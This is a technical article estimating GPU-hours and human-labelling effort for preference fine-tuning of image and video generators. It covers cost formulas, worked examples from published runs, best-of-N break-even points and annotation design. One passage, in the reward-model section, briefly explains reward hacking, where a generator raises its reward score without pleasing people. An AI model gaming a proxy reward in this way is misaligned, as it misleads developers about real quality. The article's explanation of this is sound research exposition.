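# The compute and human-labelling costs of preference fine-tuning for image and video generators

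## How preference fine-tuning works and where its two costs arise

Preference fine-tuning is further training of an image or video generator so that people like its outputs better. The generator has already learned from a very large collection of captioned images or clips and can produce an output from a written prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts it using judgements of which of two outputs is better, or how many points out of five an output deserves. These judgements come from people or from a second network that has learned to predict people's choices. Developers use the technique to reduce faults left by the first round of training, such as malformed hands or the wrong number of objects.

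Preference fine-tuning is expensive because it requires many generated samples, each of which takes dozens of passes through a large network, and human judgements, which take paid and supervised time. Compute is measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and labelling in hours of work. Many methods that reduce one increase the other.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image or video through a series of denoising steps. The two families have different theoretical origins, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that their sampling steps have the same form, so this section uses the flow version to describe both.

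Training takes a real image x_0 and random noise ε of the same size and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.75 it is three parts noise to one part image. As t rises the mixture travels in a straight line, and the direction of that line, the velocity, is ε − x_0. The network v_θ receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt c, and has to predict the velocity. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over images, noise draws and values of t:

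L = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²

Generation reverses this path. The sampler starts from pure noise, evaluates the network, moves a short distance against the predicted velocity, and repeats until t reaches 0. The steps must be short because, at high noise, many pictures could have produced the same mixture, and the network can only predict their average. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, takes 40 steps by default.

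Generating new samples is the first source of extra compute. The original loss needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per training image, at a single random t. A new sample needs all 40 steps, run in sequence, before anyone can judge it.

Guidance doubles the number. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a model to make predictions both with and without the prompt and combined the two, which buys fidelity at the expense of variety. In a common notation the sampler uses

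v = v_∅ + w(v_c − v_∅)

where v_c is the prompted prediction, v_∅ the unprompted one, and a weight w above 1 exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Forty steps now cost 80 passes.

Leaving guidance out of fine-tuning saves compute but can degrade the model. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alibaba's image model in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. Without any guidance, reward scores rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and the faces of well-known people. With guidance both in generating samples and in computing updates, the images became incoherent. The team settled on using guidance only for the samples, which still avoids the second prediction during the update. Their evidence consists of example images from a single model, with no measured rates.

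### What the original loss leaves out

The velocity loss measures the average error against the images in the collection. It has no separate term for whether a hand has five fingers. A sixth finger covers a small part of the picture, so it adds little to the error, but it may make a viewer reject the whole picture. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the collection is noisy and differs from the prompts that users write.

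Fitting the data more exactly does not solve the problem. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that image quality often got worse when researchers changed the objective to track likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to real images) more strictly. Fine-tuning can bring out some of the missing ability. In the Flow-GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the right number of objects on 50% of counting prompts before fine-tuning and on 95% after it. The reward was a counting rule, so the result concerns correctness rather than taste.

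### The pipeline and its two bills

Preference fine-tuning with a reward model (a network that scores a sample for a prompt) has six stages. Many developers first run supervised fine-tuning on selected examples so that the later stages start from a stable model.

| Stage | Compute | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | Little, unless trial samples screen them | Little |
| Generate samples to judge | High | None |
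| Collect judgements | None, if people judge | High |
| Fit the reward model | Modest | None beyond the labels |
| Update the generator | High, above all with fresh samples | None |
| Evaluate | Moderate | Some, if people vote |

ImageReward, an early reward model for images, shows how much human labelling preference data can require. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and the images made from them. They used four to nine existing images per prompt, so they did not have to generate any, but this option isn't available to anyone who needs judgements of a new model's output. Labellers from a professional annotation company flagged problematic prompts, rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the images. Inspectors double-checked every annotation. After two months the project had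 valid labels for 8,878 prompts and 136,892 compared pairs. Ranking produces many pairs from each set of images, since an order among nine images contains 36 pairs.

The reward model then learns from the pairs. The usual method, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that each sample has a hidden score r and that the chance of a person preferring one sample to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a preferred sample x_w and a rejected one x_l, the loss is

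L = −E log σ(r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred sample leads by 2 points, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the chance nor the loss, so a Bradley–Terry score has no meaning by itself. Pointwise labels avoid this limitation because they rate each sample on a fixed scale, and the reward model can learn them by ordinary regression.

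ImageReward picked the human favourite in 65.1% of test pairs, while two annotators agreed with each other about 65.3% of the time. The model is therefore roughly as good a judge as one more annotator and takes only a network pass to run, but a generator trained against it will also learn its mistakes. Yan and Cheng (2026) argue more generally in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that training optimises a proxy for what people want, so a higher score need not mean a better picture. A rise in score when people like the outputs no better, or less, is usually called reward hacking.

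Updating the generator is the stage with the widest choice of methods, which the sections on training cover. Xue and colleagues used 8 H800 processors for Stable Diffusion, 32 for flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video. The cost also depends on how long the processors run, and the next section gives the formula. Video takes more compute because one rollout, a sample generated by the current model for training, can take dozens to hundreds of denoising steps plus the decoding of frames, according to *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on fine-tuning video generators. Scoring also takes compute, but it need not add much delay. The Qwen team ran its reward models as remote services in the background, so nearly all of the scoring delay overlapped with generation.

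Evaluation again requires human judgment. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen-Image-2.0-RL's Elo rating for text-to-image rose from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where users vote between anonymous pairs of images. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means that voters would prefer the new model's image to the old model's in about 61% of direct comparisons.

### Offline and online training

In offline training, the generator learns from a stored set of judged samples. Developers pay for the samples and labels once and can train on them repeatedly. But the samples came from an earlier version of the model or from a different model, so they may show faults that the current model no longer has.

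Online training generates new samples for each round of updates, so the samples match the model's current behaviour, but generating them uses compute throughout training. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this repeated sampling among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback, along with the need to train and host several large models at once.

People are generally too slow to score samples during online training. The ImageReward annotators took two months to cover fewer than 9,000 prompts, whereas Xue and colleagues trained on more than 10,000, with a group of new samples for each. Online training therefore relies on a reward model, an AI judge or a rule, which uses compute in place of human time.

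### Staying close to the starting model

A generator that chases a reward without restraint can drift a long way from what it learned originally. The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

where p_θ is the model in training, p_ref the frozen starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. In a flow model the penalty reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two networks predict. Computing it takes an extra pass through the starting model at each step on which the method trains.

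The two main papers of 2025 differ on whether the penalty is worth using. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues reached 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, both with and without the penalty. An automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it, though the penalised run took longer to train. Xue and colleagues saw minimal differences in performance when they dropped the penalty, and they omit it by default.

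These findings may be compatible. When Liu and colleagues trained on a human-preference reward, which is closer to what Xue and colleagues mostly used, quality scores also held up without the penalty. But the outputs converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. A score computed one image at a time cannot measure this loss of variety. Someone who drops the penalty to save compute should at least look at several samples per prompt.

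### Training all the weights or a few

Full-parameter training updates every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and adds a pair of thin trainable matrices to each layer it adapts. For a layer of 3,072 by 3,072 weights, a rank-32 pair has about 197,000 trainable weights instead of 9.4 million. On the language model GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three. Switching off the added matrices also restores the starting model, so the KL penalty can be computed without a second copy in memory.

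LoRA does little to reduce the compute needed to generate samples. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured 43–50% less compute for a backward pass than in full fine-tuning, but 0.6–7.3% more for a forward pass. These percentages come from a small control policy with 675,609 parameters and will not carry over exactly to an image model. The difference between the two passes should carry over, because LoRA still runs the whole network in each forward pass, and rollouts consist entirely of forward passes.

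The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA matched the quality of full-parameter reinforcement learning, but all of them used language models. For image generators, the Qwen report says that researchers have tested most reinforcement learning methods with LoRA and that full-parameter training at scale remains underexplored, so a saving measured under LoRA is weaker evidence for a developer who plans to train every weight.

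### Where language-model methods stop fitting

Much of the method comes from language models, but it does not transfer directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives the exact likelihood of the whole answer, which reinforcement learning uses to make good answers more probable. For an image from a diffusion model, the exact likelihood is intractable, as Black and colleagues explain. The reward also arrives only after the last denoising step. Language-model trainers often score only the finished answer too, but an unfinished image is unusually hard to judge. When Xu and colleagues applied ImageReward to predictions of the final image made partway through a 40-step run, all of them scored low up to about step 15, and good and bad samples became generally distinguishable only after step 30. A trainer must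 therefore run most of the denoising steps before learning whether a sample is good, and then decide which steps deserve the credit.

### A short history

ImageReward appeared in April 2023, and Black and colleagues published DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, the following month. Diffusion-DPO, which learns from preference pairs, followed late that year. Stability AI soon applied it to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both released in May 2025, brought to image generators GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each sample relative to the average of its group. By 2026 companies were using preference fine-tuning to build production models, including Qwen-Image-2.0. In a Google Scholar count from January 2026, Liu and colleagues found that 6.5% of alignment studies on diffusion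 or language models dealt with diffusion models.

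## Estimating the compute bill before a run

A developer can estimate the compute for an online run from a few settings before renting any processors. The unit is one forward pass of the generator over one sample at the training resolution. In that unit, one training iteration costs

C = P × K × (g_s·S + 3·g_u·T + k·T + r)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P, K | Prompts per iteration, and samples per prompt |
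| S | Denoising steps that produce each sample |
| T | Steps on which the method then trains |
| g_s, g_u | Guidance factors for sampling and for updating: 2 with guidance, 1 without |
| k | 1 if a KL penalty needs a pass through the frozen starting model, otherwise 0 |
| r | Cost of scoring one sample, converted into generator passes |

The factor of 3 comes from the backward pass. A forward pass multiplies the data in each layer by that layer's weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of about the same size, one to work out how the weights should change and one to carry the error to the previous layer. A trained step therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes, while a step that only generates takes one. In offline training, the generation term is counted once, outside the iteration.

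Scoring often takes a small share of the compute. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs this kind of training partly on cheap interruptible processors, used an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge the text in generated images. The generator had 20 billion parameters and took 20 steps per image, so by parameter count alone, one pass of the judge takes 2% as much compute as generating the image. A judge that writes out its reasoning would need more compute.

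### A worked example

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, published timings that allow a check of the formula. They fine-tuned the open image model FLUX.1-dev in two ways. In the setting of Xue and colleagues, each image takes 25 denoising steps and the method trains on 14 of them, chosen at random. In their own, it trains on 4. Without guidance, a KL penalty or scoring, the costs per sample are

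25 + 3 × 14 = 67 and 25 + 3 × 4 = 37,

a saving of 45%. The measured time per iteration fell from 291 seconds to about 150, or 48–49%. Simply adding up the network passes, 39 against 29, would have suggested a saving of only 26%. Papers often list passes for generation and training in separate columns, and a reader who sums them will underrate any method that trains on fewer steps.

The same approach can estimate absolute times. Li and colleagues report 9.3 seconds for a 25-step image, or 0.37 seconds per pass, and each of their 32 processors handled 12 images per iteration. The formula then gives 299 seconds for the first setting and 165 for the second, 3% and 10% above the measured times. The ratio between the measured times fits better if a trained step takes as long as 3.8 passes rather than 3, so a budget should allow for 3 to 4 passes per trained step.

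Reducing the trained steps from 14 to 4 saves 30 units. Going from 4 to 1 saves only 9 more and leaves 28 units, 25 of them for generation. Once training is down to 4 steps, the only large saving left is therefore in generation. The fastest variant that Li and colleagues tested generates in 8 steps and trains on 4, which comes to 20 units, an estimated saving of 70% compared with the 71% they measured.

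Other settings change both the total and the percentage:

| Trained steps (of 25) | Basic cost | With KL penalty | Guidance in sampling only | Guidance in sampling and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 67 | 81 | 92 | 134 |
| 4 | 37 | 41 | 62 | 74 |
| 1 | 28 | 29 | 53 | 56 |
| Saving from 14 to 4 | 45% | 49% | 33% | 45% |

Using guidance only during sampling, as the Qwen team does, reduces the benefit of training on fewer steps to a third. A published percentage saving applies to a new run only if that run splits its compute between generation and training in roughly the same way.

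### Where the formula is too simple

The weight of 3 applies when training updates every parameter and keeps all intermediate results in memory. LoRA's backward pass needs less compute, so a trained step is equivalent to only about 2 forward passes, and the saving in the example drops to 38%. Training a large model often involves discarding intermediate results to save memory and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds a forward pass and raises the weight to about 4.

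The number of passes also doesn't determine the running time. The formula leaves out encoding the prompt, decoding the finished image, updating the weights and copying them to the processors that generate. Generation and training can also run at different efficiencies, so both are worth timing on the real hardware. Lai and colleagues found that generation and training each took about half of the iteration on four H100 processors.

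When a method generates more samples than it trains on, each term needs its own K. Xue and colleagues tested this approach on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps, generating up to 256 images per prompt and training on the 8 best and 8 worst. If training covers 60% of the steps, their usual share, an iteration with 256 images takes 6.4 times as much compute as one with 16. The model learned in fewer iterations, but it would have to learn more than six times as fast to save compute. Xue and colleagues left the technique as an optional extension because of the compute needed for sampling.

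The number of iterations is the hardest quantity to predict. Lai and colleagues reached their target scores in 20 to 59 iterations, depending on the task and resolution, while Li and colleagues trained for up to 300. A short pilot gives a better estimate than another team's count, since the number needed depends on the reward, the learning rate and the number of samples per iteration. A pilot also helps avoid changes that reduce the compute per iteration but require so many more iterations that they save nothing overall.

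### Why video costs more

Each pass through the network takes much more compute for video than for a still image, because the network has far more data to process. Generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which the network divides into patches called tokens. In the 11-billion-parameter video model described in *Open-Sora 2.0* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a still image of 768 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 48 by 48 patches, or 2,304 tokens. A five-second clip of 129 frames at the same size becomes 33 such grids, or 76,032 tokens.

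Most of the network's layers process each token separately, so they need 33 times as much computation for the clip as for the image. Attention, which lets tokens exchange information, compares every token with every other, so its computation grows by 33², or about 1,090. By the standard formulas for transformers, attention in a network this wide needs about an eighth as much computation as the other layers for the image, and about four times as much for the clip. One pass over the clip therefore needs roughly 150 times as much computation as one pass over the image.

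The measured gap is similar. On eight H200 processors, the Open-Sora team trained on 13.8 images per second at this size but only 0.08 clips, a ratio of about 170. Part of that gap comes from the configuration rather than the extra computation, since the setup for long clips processed only 1.6 images per second. Resolution matters as much as length. Moving the same 129 frames from 256 to 768 pixels multiplied the tokens by 9 and made training 40 times slower.

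Memory adds to the cost, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer for every token. For high-resolution clips, *Open-Sora 2.0* recomputed these results in all of the network's blocks and moved some of the stored data to the host computer's memory. It also had to split each clip across four processors, which exchange data during every pass. The split lost little efficiency, with the processors running at 35.8% of their peak arithmetic rate, compared with 38.2% without it. But it requires fast links between processors and occupies four of them with a single sample. Large images can also need splitting. Lai and colleagues used pairs of processors to generate images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Using guidance in the updates doubles memory use, according to Xue and colleagues.

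The generator decodes the tokens into frames once per sample, so decoding makes up a larger share of the compute bill when a developer uses fewer denoising steps.

A decoder with stronger compression would reduce all of these compute requirements. The Open-Sora team built one that cuts the clip to about 19,000 tokens and makes generation more than 10 times faster. But adapting the generator to it took 25,000 further training iterations, and the result was still worse than the original model. A preference run therefore has to use the base model's existing compression.

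Developers therefore limit the size and number of samples. Xue and colleagues trained their text-to-video model on clips of 480 by 480 pixels. For HunyuanVideo-1.5, Li and colleagues used 8 prompts with 8 clips each, 25 denoising steps and 6 trained steps. That comes to 2,752 passes per iteration, less than a fifth of the 14,208 in their less compute-intensive image setting, although each video pass takes far more compute.

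### What real runs have used

Most papers report how many processors a run used but not for how long. Xue and colleagues, for example, give the number of H800s for each task but not the hours. The table lists other runs.

| Source | Model and task | Processors | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev, images | 32 Nvidia GPUs, type not stated | Up to 300 iterations |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, images | 24 H20 | Not stated |
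| Li and colleagues | HunyuanImage-3.0 (80 billion parameters), images | 512 Nvidia GPUs, type not stated | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | HunyuanVideo-1.5, text to video | 64 H800 | Not stated |
| Xue and colleagues | SkyReels-I2V, image to video | 32 H800 | Not stated |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen-Image (20 billion parameters), images | 4 H100, plus up to 8 interruptible H100 | 20 to 59 iterations to reach the target score |

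Only the FLUX run is described in enough detail to calculate its total compute. At 150 seconds per iteration, 300 iterations on 32 GPUs take about 400 GPU-hours. With 14 trained steps, the same run would take about 780 GPU-hours.

Converting GPU-hours to money adds another large uncertainty. Lai and colleagues looked up H100 prices at three cloud providers in June 2026 and found an average of $10.08 per GPU-hour on demand and $2.87 for interruptible machines. If the FLUX run had used H100s, it would have cost about $4,000 at the first price and $1,100 at the second. Two papers can therefore report very different costs for the same amount of computing.

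One sum in circulation has a different problem. Lai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on these generators is expensive, and as an example they cite a commercial-level video model that took 4,160 GPU-days on H200s and cost $200,000. Their reference is to *Open-Sora 2.0*, where the figure covers the whole training of the video model:

| Training stage in *Open-Sora 2.0* | GPU-days (H200) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
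|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | 4,160 | $199,600 |

The total is evidence about pretraining and should not appear in a budget for preference fine-tuning, since none of these stages is preference fine-tuning. It also understates the cost of building a video model from scratch, because the team started from the FLUX weights and did not count the cost of training them.

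Preference fine-tuning can still take a lot of compute. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports about a million H100 GPU-hours, ten times the Open-Sora total. But that figure covers all the paper's experiments, which used several methods on two sizes of video model and an image model, so it isn't the compute for a single run either.

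### Costs that published figures often omit

The Open-Sora total covers only one complete run, as do most estimates. A project budget also has to include the runs that lead up to that run.

Searching for good settings can use more compute than another model's entire training run. Ye and colleagues spent over 15% of their compute, about 150,000 GPU-hours, on choosing settings for the methods they compared against. That is about 1.5 times the compute used to train Open-Sora. Some of the search runs were unusable. After 256 iterations, two of the methods had produced models whose videos people liked less than the original model's, so the team halved the length of training.

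Suppose a team tests six settings, each for a quarter of the planned run length, then loses the full run halfway through and restarts it from the beginning. The team uses three runs' worth of compute to complete one, so the 400 GPU-hours in the FLUX example become 1,200.

Papers often leave reward servers out of the hardware they report. Lai and colleagues ran their reward model on separate machines and excluded it from their timings because it caused no delay, but those machines still cost money. Ye and colleagues used 512 GPUs to host reward models, twice as many as they used to train their smaller video model. A large video reward model can therefore make r an important term even when it adds nothing to the time per iteration.

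Evaluation requires additional samples, usually generated with more denoising steps than training uses. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Li and colleagues trained with 10 steps and evaluated with 40. Testing ten checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, with four images per prompt and 40 unguided steps, takes 1.6 million passes, compared with about 4.3 million for the whole FLUX run with 4 trained steps. Human comparisons also take people's time. Ye and colleagues collected about 9,600 of them from fifteen researchers.

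Hardware faults and idle time are the last items in the estimate. The Open-Sora team kept spare machines and an automatic recovery system, and reported that their processors were in use more than 99% of the time. Teams on interruptible machines face more disruption. In tests by Lai and colleagues, a conventional system took about two minutes to restart a pair of processors after losing one.

### When generating several samples is cheaper

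Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the generator. For each request, the service generates N samples, scores them and returns the best. This costs nothing in advance, but every request costs N times as much to generate, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper once the service has handled enough requests.

Suppose that fine-tuning takes M iterations, and that one sample from the fine-tuned model is as good as the best of N from the original. Ignoring guidance and scoring, the two approaches cost the same after

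R = M × P × K × (S + 3T) / ((N − 1) × S_serve)

requests, where S_serve is the number of denoising steps in the live service. The price of a pass cancels out, so the result depends on neither the model's size nor the cost of a GPU-hour, provided that training and serving use the same resolution and hardware.

The FLUX run used 300 iterations of 384 images, with 25 denoising steps and 4 trained steps. If the service also uses 25 steps, the break-even points are:

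| N that matches the fine-tuned model | Requests, one successful run | Requests, project costing three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170,000 | 511,000 |
| 4 | 57,000 | 170,000 |
| 8 | 24,000 | 73,000 |
| 16 | 11,000 | 34,000 |

For an artist who needs a few thousand pictures, generating several candidates for each and keeping the best takes less compute than fine-tuning. A public service with a million requests a day would recover the compute used for fine-tuning within hours. Fine-tuning a video model breaks even after fewer requests, because its training runs use fewer samples. With the settings that Li and colleagues chose for HunyuanVideo-1.5, a run of 300 iterations (an assumed length) would break even with best-of-4 sampling after about 11,000 requests.

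Most of the costs left out of the formula favour fine-tuning. Best-of-N has to score every sample for as long as the service runs, and at busy times it needs N times the hardware or users have to wait longer. Many services also use more denoising steps than training does. If the service in the example used 50 steps, the break-even points would halve. Both approaches need the human labels behind the reward model, so these don't affect the comparison unless users pick their own favourite from the N samples, in which case best-of-N doesn't need a reward model.

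The difficult part is finding the N at which best-of-N matches the fine-tuned model. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 samples is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. A developer can run a pilot to measure how many standard deviations fine-tuning adds to the average score, then find the matching N. If the gain is 2.5 or more, best-of-N needs at least about 100 samples per prompt, which is impractical at high volume. A higher score may not mean a better picture, so it is safer to show people the fine-tuned model's samples beside the best of N and find the N at which they have no preference.

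Average accuracy also doesn't show whether best-of-N will fail on some prompts. In the Flow-GRPO counting test, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50% to 95%. If the model had a 50% chance on every prompt before fine-tuning, five attempts and a perfect checker would succeed 97% of the time, slightly better than fine-tuning. But if it always got half the prompts right and never the other half, extra attempts would gain nothing. Generating twenty samples for each of a hundred prompts would show which case applies, using a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run.

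Only requests that the service handles before a new base model replaces the fine-tuned one count towards the break-even point. A team that changes its base model every few months has to pay for fine-tuning again each time, whereas best-of-N works with the new model immediately, as long as the reward model can still score its output reliably.

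## Collecting human preference labels and what they cost

The cost of labelling depends on who judges the samples, what they have to decide and how many people judge each one. These choices also limit what a reward model can learn, so the cheapest labels can be poor value.

### Whom to ask

People who use a generator know what they wanted from a prompt, and many will judge the results for free. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected labels through a web app that generates two images from a visitor's prompt. The visitor picks one or declares a tie, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the process repeats. The version used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people. The team paid no wages, but it had to generate every image and police the site by requiring a login, banning people who clicked implausibly fast and capping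 the number of judgements per user.

Someone who did not write the prompt has to guess what its author had in mind. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices. These annotators scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (ties earn half points). PickScore, a reward model trained on the dataset, scored 70.5%.

The drawback of free labels is that users also choose the prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times, though these make up only 4.7% of distinct prompts. A team that needs judgements on hands or small text, or on a model that isn't public yet, usually has to pay people.

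Wu and colleagues hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers for their dataset, HPDv2, none with specialised training in art. Each candidate ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% got the job. Screening on this scale is expensive. If about 82 people took the test to fill the 50 labelling places, they ranked about 24,600 groups, nearly a quarter as many as the finished training set contains.

Experts cost more, but they can judge things that ordinary workers may miss. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 art-academy graduates with backgrounds in photography, directing or fine arts. Their labels suit a tool for professionals. The Pick-a-Pic result is a reason to test whether they also predict what the general public likes.

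A cheaper option is to use experts only to screen other annotators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images. Annotators could work on its dataset, HPDv3, only if they matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from those 600. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, but a suitable annotator who would match the artists on 80% of all pairs would still fail more than a third of the time.

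For video, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators and trained them with written guidelines and reference examples (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*). Their dataset appears in the table as VideoAlign, the project's name.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Judges per item | Who judged | Generators covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | 136,892 pairs | Annotator's ranking, checked by an inspector | Staff recruited through an annotation company | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB |
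| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 pairs | 1 | Volunteer users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants |
| HPDv2 | Wu and colleagues | 798,090 choices | 1 in training, 10 in the test set | Contract workers | 9 models (4 in training), plus real photographs |
| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million pairs | 9 to 19, except for Midjourney users' own picks | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 16 models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, plus real photographs |
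| VideoAlign | Liu and colleagues | 182,000 pairs | 3, plus a reviewer if they disagree | Professional annotators | 12 video models from June 2023 to September 2024 |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | Li and colleagues | Over 130,000 images with prompts | At least 3 | 80 art-academy graduates | A balanced mix of models |

The sizes in the table are not directly comparable. In HPDv2's training set, each labeller ranked four images at a time, and each ranking counts as six choices. Across the training and test sets, the 798,090 choices came from only 111,515 rankings. Pairs from the same ranking also carry overlapping information. Nine images have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most as much information as 18.5 independent yes-or-no answers, although it yields 36 pairs. One misplaced image can make up to eight of those pairs wrong. Qwen-Image-Bench's size instead understates the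 labelling work, since its 130,000 images represent at least 390,000 separate reviews.

*HPSv3* lists ten annotators per image for HPDv2 in its comparison table, but that number applies only to the 400 groups in the test set. A reward model trained on HPDv2 learns from one annotator's judgment of each example.

### What to ask

A single question about overall preference is the quickest to answer, but annotators need a rule for cases where one image looks better and the other matches the prompt better. Existing datasets use conflicting rules. Wu and colleagues told their labellers to prefer an attractive, undistorted image to a badly distorted one that fits the prompt better. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues put the match with the prompt first in their paired comparisons. A team that merges datasets therefore mixes labels made under different rules. The training data for the final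 HPSv3 reward model, for instance, combined HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and new labels.

Separate questions avoid some of this conflict. For each pair of clips, the VideoAlign annotators chose one winner for visual quality, one for motion and one for the match with the prompt, so a developer can later give motion more weight without buying new labels. But each question adds annotation time. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a video reward model on Video-Bench, a public dataset in which four annotators rated every clip on nine dimensions, or 36 ratings per clip.

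Li and colleagues divided image quality into 56 narrow points, such as anatomical fidelity and text accuracy. Annotators see only the points that matter for the prompt and score each one 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass or 2 for exceptional quality. This makes it easier to trace a low total to a particular weakness.

Marking defects gives similar information for less effort. In the ImageReward project, Xu and colleagues had annotators tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, blur and violence before they ranked the images. On average across prompt categories, 21% of images had body problems and 3% had repeated content. A team can use these figures to decide which fault to work on first, which it could not do from rankings alone.

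### Comparing two samples or scoring one

Pairwise labels can capture small differences, since a viewer may clearly prefer one of two clips that both deserve four points out of five. But *SoliReward* (2025) points out that a forced choice between two equally good samples adds noise. Allowing ties helps. Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images without ties, two without ties and two with ties, and the last design gave the best agreement and kept users most engaged. Liu and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry loss so that the reward model could learn from ties. On their benchmark, accuracy with ties included rose from 52% to 61% for visual quality and from 59% to 65% for motion, but overall accuracy barely changed.

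Pointwise labels work only if people agree on what the points mean. *SoliReward* finds much of the noise at the boundaries between scores, where one person gives a three and another a four. It reports about 89% agreement on simple yes-or-no questions, although that may be largely because the questions are easier. The annotation guide in *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a five-point scale and has 15 example images for each score on each of four dimensions, so someone has to choose 300 images before labelling starts.

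Liu and colleagues' test of the two formats is the more informative one because the same annotators gave both kinds of label to the same videos. The team trained one reward model on the pairwise choices and another on the scores. On pairs of clips from newer video models, excluding ties, the pairwise model picked the human favourite 72.6% of the time and the pointwise model 70.2%. On a benchmark made up mostly of clips from older models, both did so about 71% of the time. The test somewhat favours the pairwise model because it was trained on the same kind of choice used to evaluate it.

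The Qwen-Image-2.0-RL report, by contrast, favours scoring images individually (pointwise labels) over comparing them in pairs. Xu and colleagues collected two datasets on aesthetic quality and texture, with images from the same pool of generators. In one, annotators gave each image up to five points for quality and up to five for fidelity. In the other, they chose between two images made from the same prompt. The team fine-tuned the same type of vision-language model on each dataset, then used each fine-tuned model as the reward for training the image generator. The pointwise reward produced better textures and fewer artefacts, so the team adopted pointwise labels for all its reward models of this type.

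The published evidence for this result consists of example images for three prompts, without votes or scores. Annotators comparing pairs had to consider the match with the prompt first, but the pointwise scale did not include it. The better images could therefore come from this difference in criteria rather than from the scoring format. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer information in absolute scores, but their training method, GRPO, subtracts the average score of each group of samples, which removes much of the information about the group's overall quality.

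The two findings can both be true because one concerns predicting human choices and the other concerns the images a model generates after training. The measured advantage of pairwise labels is about two percentage points on one benchmark, and nobody has yet quantified the advantage that the Qwen team saw.

The number of judgements needed may matter more than this difference. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that a judge that compares samples in pairs needs G(G − 1)/2 comparisons to cover a group of G. For 16 samples, that means 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, compared with 16 if it scores each sample separately. A Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't need these extra comparisons because it scores each sample alone, although it learns from pairs.

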